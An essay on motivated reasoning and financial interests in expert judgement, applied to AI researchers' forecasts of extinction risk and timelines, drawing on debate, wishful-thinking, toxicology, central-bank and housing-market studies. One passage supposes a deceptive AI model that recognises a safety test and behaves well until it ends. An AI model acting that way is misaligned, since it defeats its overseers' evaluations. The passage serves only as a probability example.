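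Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a prize of up to €50. Giving a statement an 80% probability meant a 96% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 36% chance if it was false. Still, debaters gave about 7 percentage points more probability to statements that helped their side than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win, so this wasn't just confidence in their own skill.

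An hour of debate didn't bring the two sides together. The gaps afterwards were about 5 and 8 points, and neither had changed by more than chance could explain. The debaters could name more of the other side's arguments than before, so they had been listening. The next day, the gap on factual questions was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debate.

The effect was smaller than in most laboratory studies. Averaged over three measures, including donations to charities connected with the motion, it was about a fifth of the laboratory average. The gap on factual questions was about 10 points among the less experienced half of the debaters and about 4 among the more experienced half, but both halves were about equally overconfident in their side's case. The competitions' judges, mostly experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias fairly well, so people in this community evidently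 know about the bias but still show it.

Believing one's own case may make it easier to persuade others. Debaters whose opinions happened to fit their assigned side scored higher. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment with 688 people. Those who knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test became about 6 percentage points more confident that they had. They stayed more confident when they had to bet on their own results, and confidence made them more persuasive. Founders who have to convince investors and campaigners who have to convince donors have a similar reason to believe what they tell them.

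Paying people to give a particular opinion can also change what they choose for themselves. In an experiment by Chen and Gesche that Schwardmann and colleagues include in their comparison, some of the 99 participants earned a commission for recommending an investment. These participants were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to choose it for themselves. They would have had no reason to do so if they had only pretended to like it.

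### Hoping for a price or a victory

Mayraz's experiment tests wishful thinking more directly, because participants don't have to argue for a position. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. In half of the sessions, the students were "farmers", who earned more if the price was high. In the other half, they were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. Both groups saw the same charts and received a bonus for accurate predictions.

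The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, and chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 5,000 experiments. Poultry Times' *Glowlit Update*, a market column and so a weak source for a scientific result, reports that 63% of farmers predicted above-average prices and nearly 62% of bakers predicted below-average ones. The gap was wider for charts that left people less certain. Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not narrow the gap.

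Confident students were more biased than hesitant ones, and those who thought market prices are predictable were more biased than those who didn't. This makes it unlikely that the students considered the task hopeless and just picked the number they liked. It also suggests that an expert's confidence about the future of AI isn't a sign that her interests haven't affected her forecasts.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez later used a similar design and found the opposite tendency. In other experiments with money prizes, Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and Barron found none when people revised their estimates of their chances of winning.

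Participants may hide some of the bias by using their predictions as insurance. Suppose a baker privately expects a low price. If she predicts a high one, she will earn the accuracy bonus if the price is high, which is when she does badly as a baker. If she dislikes risk, she might predict a high price without believing it. Such insurance pushes predictions away from the desired outcome, so it could make Mayraz's result understate the bias, or make a weak bias look like pessimism.

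Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is optimism real?*, asked American football fans to predict the winner of a single game and offered either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. About half of them predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the others predicted a game between two teams they didn't care about. Fans were much more likely to pick their favourite team than neutral participants were to pick that same team, even when a correct answer earned $50. Many of the fans who picked their team also gave answers to follow-up questions suggesting that they believed their prediction.

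The large payment makes it hard to dismiss the predictions as insincere. But these people were not assigned teams at random, and supporters may follow different news or talk mostly to other supporters. The same objection applies to Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), who collected fans' predictions in every week of the 2008 season. Fans saw the game results and earned money for accuracy, but after four months they were still as optimistic about their own team as at the start. The study shows that a bias can last for months despite repeated correction, whatever its cause.

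### The case that wishful thinking is rare

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) reported the best-known sceptical result in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. They showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. Participants stood to gain if that colour came up in some cases and to lose in others. Across the first four experiments, they gave no higher probabilities when they stood to gain.

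Later, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next game. This time the participants did rate that team's chances more highly. But the researchers got a similar result when they drew attention to a team without offering money. People who are thinking about a team may find it easier to imagine how it could win, so attention could explain this result, just as it could explain the mock lawsuit.

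The difference between predicting an outcome and judging its probability may explain some of the disagreement. Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review pooled the results of many psychological experiments. According to Engelmann and colleagues, it found good evidence that people *predict* the outcome they want, but not that they assign it a higher *probability*. A prediction forces people to choose, so someone who thinks a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads can predict heads because she wants heads, without changing her estimate.

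If this pattern holds for AI, the form of a question may determine whether interests affect the answer. A shareholder who is unsure can choose the profitable answer to "Will AI match humans by 2035, yes or no?", but she has less room to favor her interests when asked for a probability. The extinction question asks for a probability, so the equal medians for industry and academia might be a sign that it is relatively resistant to wishful thinking. Flat predictions given in interviews may be less resistant.

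### Fearing a shock or a loss

Most of these experiments offered people something good. Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments, with 1,714 people in total, to test whether fear would produce a stronger effect. Participants saw a pattern on a screen and had to say which of two kinds it was. In the first experiment, the pattern was a set of stripes that tilted left or right and appeared for about a seventh of a second. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect whether the shock came, so the best strategy was to report the pattern accurately. But anyone who convinced herself that she had seen the harmless direction could wait in comfort.

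The researchers measured wishful thinking by how much more often people correctly identified harmless patterns than threatening ones. Later experiments used money instead of shocks.

| Task | Participants | What the bad pattern meant | Prize for a correct answer | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted stripes | 60 | Possible electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4 points |
| Tilted stripes | 221 | Possible loss of £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 17 points |
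| Eight sets of stripes in a row | 426 | Possible loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4 points |
| More red dots or more blue dots | 407 | Possible loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8 points |
| Tilted stripes | 300 | Certain loss of £0.50 | £1 | 14 points |
| Tilted stripes | 300 | No gain of £0.50 | £1 | −5 points |

The bottom two rows describe the same bet in different words. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever the good one did. Both groups could expect to end with £8. The group facing losses saw the harmless pattern too often, while the group facing gains leaned slightly the other way, perhaps because some were insuring themselves. This difference could explain why earlier experiments that offered prizes so often failed to find wishful thinking.

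Of these experiments, the shock experiment most closely resembles forecasting an AI catastrophe. People who find extinction terrible to contemplate have a reason to see ambiguous evidence as harmless, whoever employs them. Fear of catastrophe could therefore make the whole profession too optimistic, professors and engineers alike, and a survey that compared employers would not reveal the bias.

Employment could add a second fear, of losing money. For an employee with valuable shares, both fears favour a reassuring forecast. For a safety researcher whose grant depends on AI being considered dangerous, the two fears have opposite effects, and the experiments don't show which would be stronger.

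The same experiments give less support to the idea that staff expect powerful AI soon because they hope to get rich from it. The evidence for wishful thinking is weakest when people hope for a gain. But an employee who already counts her paper gains as wealth may see slow progress as a loss, just as the group that started with £16 saw a bad outcome.

### Ambiguity, delay and payment for accuracy

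In all four experiments in which Engelmann's team varied ambiguity, the bias was larger when the ambiguity was greater. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2 points for the clearest patterns and 8 for the hardest. Mayraz's result for uncertain charts agrees with this. AI forecasts are far more ambiguous than tilted stripes, as researchers' sensitivity to the wording of the extinction question showed. A wish or a fear could therefore easily influence them.

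Payment for accuracy helps much less than one might expect. Engelmann and colleagues started from a model in which people weigh comfort against accuracy. In slightly simplified notation, it gives

bias = 2*A* / (*M* + 2*C*)

where *A* is the dread that the threat causes, *M* is the prize for accuracy, and *C* is the mental cost of believing something against the evidence, which rises as the evidence becomes clearer. If *A* is 1, *C* is 4 and *M* is 2, the bias is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Raising the prize to 12 should halve it to 10 points.

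In the second experiment, however, the researchers raised the prize 80-fold, from 10 pence to £8, and the gap stayed at about 17 points. Participants had noticed the larger prize, because they took longer and concentrated harder. Making the threatened loss 50 times larger raised the gap by only about 3 points, which may have been chance. The researchers therefore proposed another model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit but not beyond it. The limit depends on how ambiguous the evidence is, and the size of the stakes hardly matters.

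A larger prize reduced wishful thinking only when people could respond by getting better evidence. In the dot experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a screen of 100 dots contained more red or more blue. Those who always counted the dots showed little wishful thinking and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. The higher prize reduced the bias among those who sometimes counted but made no difference among those who never did.

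Some questions about AI allow something like counting. Researchers can measure the length of the programming tasks a model can complete and check whether that length is growing, which limits how far interests can distort a forecast of timelines. They have much less to count when the question is whether an AI system smarter than any human would obey people. If the dot experiment is a good guide, interests should distort beliefs about danger more than beliefs about timelines, at least when both matter equally to the person.

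These experiments cover long delays least. Engelmann's participants waited seconds for the shock, and the football fans waited days for a result. A researcher who predicts that machines will do every task better than people by 2047 may have retired before the outcome is known. Under the weighing model, delay should increase the distortion, since she can enjoy a comforting belief for decades before it harms her. But the payment results count against that model, and a threat twenty years away may also cause less fear than one eight seconds away. The football fans' forecasts suggest only that frequent match results don't remove the distortion, so AI forecasters, who rarely learn how their forecasts turned out, have no obvious advantage.

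### Reading the same evidence differently without bias

Motivated reasoning is very hard to distinguish from honest disagreement outside an experiment. Suppose a company tests a new model for deception and the model passes. An engineer at the company and a safety researcher at a nonprofit read the test report. Before reading it, both thought there was a 20% chance that the model was deceptive, and both agree that an honest model would certainly pass.

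The engineer and the safety researcher disagree about how likely a deceptive model is to recognise the test and behave well until it ends. The engineer puts the probability at 20%, and the safety researcher puts it at 90%. For the engineer, the pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 as evidence of deception, and her odds of deception fall from 0.25 to 0.05, a probability of about 5%. For the safety researcher, the ratio is 0.9, and the odds fall only to 0.225, a probability of about 18%.

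The engineer and the safety researcher both reasoned correctly from what they already believed about tests, though an onlooker would see an employee welcome a result that suits her employer and a safety researcher dismiss it. A third reader, a colleague of the engineer, might believe that deceptive models pass 90% of the time, dislike where that leads, and persuade herself while reading that the figure is 20%. She would also end up at 5%, so nobody could tell from the two colleagues' conclusions which of them had changed her assumption to get there.

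Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised this problem for research on political opinion, as has the political scientist Andrew Little. The problem also arises in research on optimism. Engelmann and colleagues note that some psychologists claimed people respond less to bad news about their future than to good news, but critics showed that unbiased revision of beliefs could produce the same results. Van den Steen's account of why people overrate what they choose is another explanation that doesn't require biased reasoning.

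Assigning interests at random separates their effect from that of earlier beliefs. The farmers and bakers in Mayraz's experiment had, on average, the same beliefs about wheat before they learned their roles, and the debaters' average beliefs were the same before they learned their sides. Earlier beliefs therefore couldn't have caused the gaps that opened afterward. Random assignment doesn't show whether the interest worked through desire or only through attention.

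Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers at a frontier company, so they would need other ways to distinguish the engineer from her colleague. They could ask both, before the test, how often a deceptive model would pass. The engineer would say 20% and her colleague 90%. Or they could hide which company made the model. If the colleague trusted the test when her own employer's model passed, but not when a rival's did, her earlier beliefs about tests in general would not explain the difference.

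### From an afternoon's interest to a career

None of these participants was judging the future of AI with a career at stake, but some of the findings probably carry over. Trivial interests shifted what people sincerely believed, even when the shift cost them money, and intelligence and practice did not fully protect the debaters from bias. An expert's sincerity and training are therefore weak evidence that she is unbiased.

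The claim that company staff can't face the danger is closest to the experiment with threatened shocks. The claim that safety campaigners have talked themselves into believing in doom is closest to the debate experiment, since arguing that AI is deadly is part of their work. But the debaters persuaded themselves whichever side they were assigned, so the same effect could apply to company spokespeople and professional sceptics, who also argue for a living.

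It is less clear how the size of an interest affects the bias. If Engelmann's second model is right, a founder with $19.9 billion in shares and an assistant with $50,000 could be about equally biased, because both have something to lose and the same ambiguous evidence. The proposed comparison of early and late recruits at Anthropic would then find no difference, even though money had influenced both groups. Mayraz's data suggest that larger interests do produce more bias, since halving what farmers and bakers could gain roughly halved the bias, but he had too few participants in that condition to rule out chance.

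The results are also weak evidence about any particular person. Most of Engelmann's participants leaned towards the comforting answer, but some leaned towards the frightening one, and individuals tended to lean the same way in both halves of the trials. Some people seem to expect the worst so that they won't be disappointed. A naturally pessimistic engineer with a large shareholding might well overestimate the danger.

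In the debates, differences between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters on factual questions shrank over the hour, but differences between debaters assigned to opposite sides mostly remained. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persists when people have to keep arguing for their side. The debaters got a new motion and a new side in the next round, whereas people who work on AI may argue the same side for ten years.

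If a 7-point gap between debaters means that one side gives a statement 52% and the other 59%, their odds differ by a factor of about 1.33. As a rough estimate, an interest that changed the odds of extinction by the same factor would turn an estimate of 5% into one of 6.5%. The equal medians in industry and academia don't rule out a shift that small, but it would explain very little of the disagreement among AI researchers. The middle half of their answers in the December 2024 survey ran from 1% to 25%, and the odds at those two points differ by a factor of 33. Moving someone from 1% to 25% would take about twelve shifts of the debaters' size. That many shifts could accumulate over a career, but a two-day tournament can't show whether they do.

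## Financial ties and expert opinion in other professions

Researchers in other professions have compared the opinions of people who had a stake in one answer for years, far longer than a debating tournament lasts, with those of colleagues who had no such stake. But people weren't randomly assigned to work for a chemical company, for example, so these comparisons lack the main advantage of the experiments. Differences in opinion could again be due to sorting by belief or private information, and each study needs checking for both.

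### Toxicologists and the failed test

Toxicologists are probably the nearest parallel to AI researchers, since many of them judge the dangers of products that their employers sell. Much of their evidence comes from animal tests, and they have to decide how far the results apply to people. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked members of the US Society of Toxicology whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports that 22% of toxicologists in industry agreed, compared with 48.9% at universities and 52.7% in government.

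Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report in a shorter version of *Intuitive Toxicology* that, among the 170 participating toxicologists, those in industry were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests predict effects on human health. They tended to be less confident than the others only when a test had found evidence of cancer. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, because a chemical company benefits when people trust the tests its products pass and doubt the ones they fail.

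Slovic and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1993, and 150 of the 490 members of the Canadian toxicology society replied. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's reaction | 71.7% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | 58.3% | 56.4% | 42.1% |

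Agreement was lower in every group when the question mentioned cancer. Toxicologists have a good reason for caution, since experimenters usually give animals much larger doses than people encounter. But agreement fell 26 points in industry and only 12 or 13 elsewhere. Each group had 37 to 60 people, so changing at most ten answers would have closed the gap between industry and universities. The Canadian result is weak evidence on its own, but it matches the American one.

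Slovic and colleagues warn that employers may not be the cause of the toxicologists' disagreement. The industry toxicologists had done more product testing and more work with human subjects, while the academics had done more laboratory research and less risk assessment. Someone who has seen several chemicals give rats tumours without harming the workers who handle them might reasonably doubt the next positive result, because she has information that others lack. Career choice could also contribute, because a toxicologist who thinks that whatever harms rats will harm people has a reason to avoid the chemical industry.

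Even so, these small surveys found that opinions differed by employer, while the much larger AI survey found equal medians on the extinction question. Perhaps employers influence opinion less in AI, but the questions also differed. The toxicologists had to say whether they would believe a result that could take a product off the market. An estimate of the chance of human extinction doesn't threaten any particular product as directly.

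### Nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the opinions of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste. They appear to be the same people whom Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues had surveyed by post for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. That survey covered Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. About two thirds of the scientists contacted replied, a much higher rate than the AI surveys achieved.

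Scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations, for private research laboratories or as business consultants. The difference did not depend on their field of research. Field might otherwise have explained it, because life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, and a nuclear laboratory presumably hires more physicists than biologists.

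Government employees were on both sides of this divide. Federal agencies produced much of the waste in these states, while state and local governments had to answer to the people living near it. An employer's stake in the waste therefore predicts the pattern better than whether the employer was public or private. Another possible explanation is that federal staff knew more about how the waste was stored.

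But the scientists also differed by employer on broader questions, such as how near an environmental disaster was and whether it is acceptable to impose risks on people who haven't consented. A job at a nuclear laboratory gives a physicist an obvious reason to think that storing waste is safe, but much less reason to change her general views about consent. That makes sorting more plausible, since people with different values may have chosen different employers to begin with.

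### Researchers who would rather not think about it

In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 AI and biotechnology researchers from universities, companies and civil society for 30 to 80 minutes each. They found participants partly through their own contacts and did not set out to measure a gap between employers. The interviews suggest a mechanism that a survey of probabilities would miss.

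Many of the researchers were so absorbed in their technical work that they paid little attention to how it should be governed. One senior AI researcher said he would prefer not to think about policy because he found it "boring and distressing". Another interviewee thought that scientists enjoy discovery so much that they will find some reason to continue any line of research, however dangerous. That would be motivated reasoning, but the reward would be enjoyment of the work. A professor can enjoy the work as much as an engineer at a frontier company, so this motive would not produce a difference in opinion between people with different employers.

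Nathan and Hyams also noticed that interviewees who were interested in policy tended to present themselves as exceptions among their colleagues. If many researchers think this, some of them are underestimating their colleagues. This is a reason to give somewhat less weight to scientists' accounts of how other scientists avoid thinking about danger, including AI researchers' accounts of each other.

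### Doctors with ties to drug companies

In the mid-1990s, doctors debated in medical journals whether calcium-channel blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, were safe. Stelfox and colleagues, in *Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), classified 70 articles and letters as supportive, neutral or critical of the drugs. They asked the authors about their financial ties to drug companies, and 69 authors replied. Of the supportive authors, 96% had ties to a company that made the drugs, compared with 60% of the neutral authors and 37% of the critical ones.

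Of the 43 authors with ties to a maker, 23 supported the drugs, compared with only one of the 26 without ties.

Yet sorting could explain all of this. A company that wants someone to lecture about its drug is unlikely to invite a doctor who thinks it causes heart attacks. If it pays only doctors who already like the drug, nearly every supporter will end up with a financial tie, even if the payments change no one's mind. To separate the two explanations, Stelfox and colleagues would have needed to know what each doctor thought before the first payment.

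Company funding of clinical trials may also affect published opinion. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Favourable results were 1.27 times as common in the company-funded studies, and favourable conclusions were 1.34 times as common. Standard measures of trial quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, did not explain the difference.

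A company can get better results without misleading any of its scientists. It can test its drug against a weak competitor, or publish the trials that went well and delay the rest. It may also pay for a large trial only after early results look promising, in which case its drugs would do well because of what it already knew privately. But the review also found that the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their own results less often, which private information does not explain. Their authors knew the results and described them too generously.

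### Central bankers who judge their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks created money to buy large quantities of bonds, a policy called *quantitative easing* (QE). They hoped to raise economic output and keep inflation from falling too low. Economists at the same banks then studied whether the policy had worked. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared the findings of central bankers and academics across 54 studies of QE in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area.

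In the average study, the peak effect of a QE programme was to raise output by 1.57%. Studies written entirely by central bankers gave estimates about 0.72 percentage points higher than those written entirely by academics. Every central-bank paper reported a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. Central bankers also described their results in more positive language. The gap was similar when Fabo and colleagues looked only at published papers, so poor research on one side is unlikely to explain it.

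Weale and Wieladek (2023) objected in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* that the statistical method, ordinary least squares regression, may have distorted the comparison. They were not neutral, since Weale had helped to set interest rates at the Bank of England and both had published research on QE. But other economists can check their objection without considering their backgrounds. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied the same month in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*. That December, SUERF's policy brief *Fifty shades of QE* (2023) repeated that central bankers find QE more effective than academics do.

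Careers may be part of the explanation. Fabo and colleagues traced the job histories of the central-bank authors and ranked their posts on a six-point scale. Authors who reported larger effects on output tended to rise further afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in the reported effect went with a gain of about half a rank, or half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. The link was stronger for senior staff.

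This is close to what the incentive explanation predicts, but promotions can also sort people without changing their minds. If ten economists honestly disagree about QE and the bank promotes the three who rate it most highly, the senior staff will think better of QE than the profession does, even though none of the ten has changed their mind. The others may adjust their next papers if they notice who got promoted, but the promotions alone don't show that they did.

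The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, opposed QE, and studies with Bundesbank authors found it less effective at raising output than academic studies did. If central bankers gave high estimates because they had better private information about QE, Bundesbank economists should probably have given high estimates too. Their estimates instead leaned toward their managers' view. This evidence is statistically weak, and it counts against private information more than against sorting, because economists who disliked QE may have been happier working at the Bundesbank.

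Fabo and colleagues also asked central banks how involved managers were in research. Of the 24 that replied, 38% said managers always reviewed papers before release and another 21% said they often did. At a third of the banks, the board approved papers at least sometimes. An economist who expects a manager to object might change her conclusion, choose a safer topic or decide not to release a paper. The published research would then favour QE even if she privately didn't. AI companies also control what their researchers publish, so a comparison of published papers could overstate how far their staff's beliefs differ from those of academics.

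### Stock analysts who get ahead by being optimistic

In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik found a similar reward in a much larger group. They followed about 12,000 stock analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. These analysts forecast company profits, so anyone can compare their forecasts with the results. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones had better careers.

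Brokerage firms earn fees by helping companies sell shares, and a pessimistic forecast can upset a client. Hong and Kubik found that when analysts covered a company whose shares their own firm had helped sell, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Optimism helped analysts' careers even after Hong and Kubik controlled for accuracy, which private information can't easily explain. Employers apparently valued optimism for its own sake, at least up to a point.

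An analyst could respond to this reward by lying or by coming to believe her own forecasts, and her published forecast would be the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers would have to see what she did when her own money was at stake and her employer had no reason to care.

### The house-purchase test

Three economists used the collapse of the US housing market to do this. Before the crash, banks bought many home loans, bundled them together and sold investors the right to the repayments, which is called *securitisation*. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the losses helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis. Many people concluded that Wall Street bankers had seen the crash coming and kept selling for the bonuses.

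Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether securitisation managers expected a crash by looking at the homes they bought and sold for themselves. A manager who privately expects a crash may still praise mortgages at work, because her bonus depends on them. But she has no such reason to buy a holiday home at the top of the market, since she would lose her own money when prices fell. Her purchases are therefore better evidence of her beliefs than what she tells clients.

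The economists took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They excluded top executives and people who handled other kinds of debt, such as credit cards, until they had 400 middle managers. Then they used public property records to trace the homes each manager had owned between 2000 and 2010. They could also identify managers who had bought nothing, which mattered because staying out of the market could have been a sign of caution.

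For comparison, they traced 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom, so a difference between them and the managers couldn't simply reflect Wall Street pay. The lawyers served as a comparison group of prosperous people outside finance who were similar in age to the managers and worked in the same places.

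If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes before it or at least avoided buying more. The table shows what homeowners in each group did in the last three years of the boom. A "larger commitment" means buying an additional home or trading a home for a more expensive one.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
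| Larger commitments, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Larger commitments, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Larger commitments, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Homes sold without a replacement, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold without a replacement, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold without a replacement, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers made more large purchases than either comparison group in all three years. Most of the yearly differences could be due to chance, but after adjustment for age and for owning several homes, chance was very unlikely to explain the 2005 gap between managers and analysts. The managers did not sell early either. Compared with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000, trading over the decade cost the managers about 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts.

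Two further comparisons make secret knowledge even less likely. Managers who sold mortgage investments did worse with their own homes than managers who bought those investments, although critics most suspect the sellers of knowing better. Staff of the firms that suffered most in the crisis also did worse with their homes than staff of the firms that came through it best.

Cheng and colleagues checked several other explanations for the purchases, including the possibility that large bonuses tempted managers to buy houses even if they expected prices to fall. Managers who expected the boom to end should have spent cautiously relative to their income, but their average purchase rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income during the boom, much as the analysts' did. They also borrowed about the same share of the price as the other groups. They sold many of their new homes in 2007 and 2008, particularly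 if they had lost their jobs, which suggests that they hadn't foreseen the job losses.

The records don't show everything the managers owned, so some could have protected themselves by betting against housing in other ways, though this was difficult and expensive. The managers were also rich and bought good houses, so their purchases reveal little about what they thought of the riskiest loans. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the industry called the investments they handled garbage. But a trader could have known that a particular bundle of loans was bad and still expected house prices in general to keep rising.

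So the test is strong evidence against the idea that the average manager was lying about the housing market, but it doesn't show why the managers were wrong. Cheng and colleagues say that bad incentives may have distorted what the managers believed. Sorting fits the results equally well, because someone who expected a housing crash in 2004 would have had little reason to build a career in mortgages. Perhaps nobody could have recognised the bubble from the evidence available. But Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), in a preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did, so at least one group outside the banks may have judged the market better than the insiders, or been luckier.

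### ExxonMobil knew and said otherwise

ExxonMobil's record on climate change shows the opposite pattern. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined the temperature projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the scoring method. On average, the projections implied warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and they were at least as good as those of independent scientists.

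During the same period, the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science and disparaged the kind of models its own scientists were using. In 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil disputes the accusation that it knew about global warming and misled the public, but its public message clearly differed from its scientists' projections.

The scientists didn't predict too little warming, which is the error we would expect if working for an oil company had distorted their beliefs. Other scientists could check their calculations, and some of their work appeared in academic journals, so wishful projections would have been embarrassing. The company also had reason to want accurate forecasts when deciding where to invest.

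The ExxonMobil scientists who made the projections mostly did not write the company's advertisements. An executive could have read an accurate report, disliked it and sincerely convinced himself that the models were unreliable. The evidence therefore shows that the company had better information than it gave the public, but not whether each spokesman was lying. Many people in the mortgage business apparently believed the optimistic story they sold, whereas at least some people at ExxonMobil with the relevant expertise did not share the doubts the company expressed in public.

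A confidential survey of AI researchers could miss a distortion of this kind entirely. Even if every researcher at a frontier company gave an honest and unbiased estimate of extinction risk, and their median matched the academic one, their managers could still publish something more reassuring or more alarming than the researchers believed. The equal medians for industry and academia are evidence about individual researchers, but not about the accuracy of what their companies say.

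### A comparable test for AI company staff

To repeat the house-purchase test at a frontier company, researchers would need a private choice that costs an employee money if her stated belief is false and that her employer doesn't reward. Share sales would be hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues avoided trades in an employer's shares because loyalty affects those trades. An employee may also sell Anthropic shares to avoid having all her wealth in one company, whatever she thinks about AI.

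Education choices might be better evidence of what experts believe about AI timelines. An engineer who sincerely expects machines to do nearly all intellectual work within five years has little financial reason to spend four of them qualifying as an accountant, or to pay for her husband to do so. Pension savings would be harder to interpret, because she might save less if she expects AI to make everyone rich, or more if she expects her own labour to become worthless.

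Beliefs about extinction risk are much harder to test in this way. A housing crash hurts people who bought houses more than people who didn't, but extinction would hurt everyone equally, so no purchase would pay off if it happened. A long loan might look attractive to someone who expects to die before repaying it, but it would look just as attractive to someone who expects AI to make her very rich. Researchers could learn more from preparations for smaller disasters. If employees who publicly dismiss the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic were quietly buying respirators and houses in the countryside, their reassurances would look less sincere.

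The comparison groups would matter as much as the choice. Anthropic's staff have just become rich, so researchers should compare them with staff at a company outside AI that also recently sold shares to the public. Cheng and colleagues similarly used stock analysts to allow for Wall Street bonuses. A second group could be well-paid professionals of the same age in the same cities. Researchers should choose names from staff lists rather than ask for volunteers. They should also look at choices people made before joining, since those who join may already differ from those who don't.

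The toxicologists' questions would be easier to adapt. A survey could ask whether laboratory tests reliably predict how an AI model will behave after release, and then whether a model that deceives its developers in a test will probably deceive its users too. If frontier-company staff trusted tests in general as much as academics did, but trusted them much less when a model failed, they would show the same pattern as the chemical industry's toxicologists. Hiding which company made the model would again help to show whether general experience with false alarms in tests explained the difference.

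## Forecasts checked against outcomes

Cheng and colleagues could test what Wall Street believed because house prices eventually fell. The dates of some AI forecasts have also passed, so we can check which way they were wrong. If interests distort forecasts, people who profit from rapid progress would expect too much progress too soon, professional sceptics would expect too little, and people paid to work on AI's dangers would overestimate them.

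### Just in time to live forever

The oldest accusation of this kind is that the wish to stay alive, rather than money, biases forecasts. According to the *Maes-Garreau law*, people predict that an exciting technology will arrive just before they would otherwise die. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, reportedly looked for everyone who had publicly predicted when humans would copy their minds into computers, and found that every predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, proposed the law in 2007 based on this story, but nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

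Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law on predictions of human-level AI. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, they compared the predicted date with the expected date of death. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of it. Coincidence could produce nearly as many, since about 17% would fall in that window if people scattered their predictions evenly over the 30 years before and the 30 years after their deaths.

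AI Impacts ran a second test on a later version of the same data. If the law were true, people who expect to live to 80 should predict that AI is 50 years away when they are 30 and 10 years away when they are 70. But the correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Maes may still have been right about the predictions she collected, because they were about copying a mind into a computer, which might save a person from death, whereas human-level AI would not do so directly. The tests also cover only the wish to escape death. An engineer who wants her shares to rise has the same motive at 30 as at 60, so comparing forecasts by age wouldn't reveal that motive.

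### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for a different saying, that human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the 95 predictions they examined, 34 put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Career incentives could explain this. A date twenty years off makes a researcher's work seem important, and she'll probably have moved on before anyone can prove her wrong.

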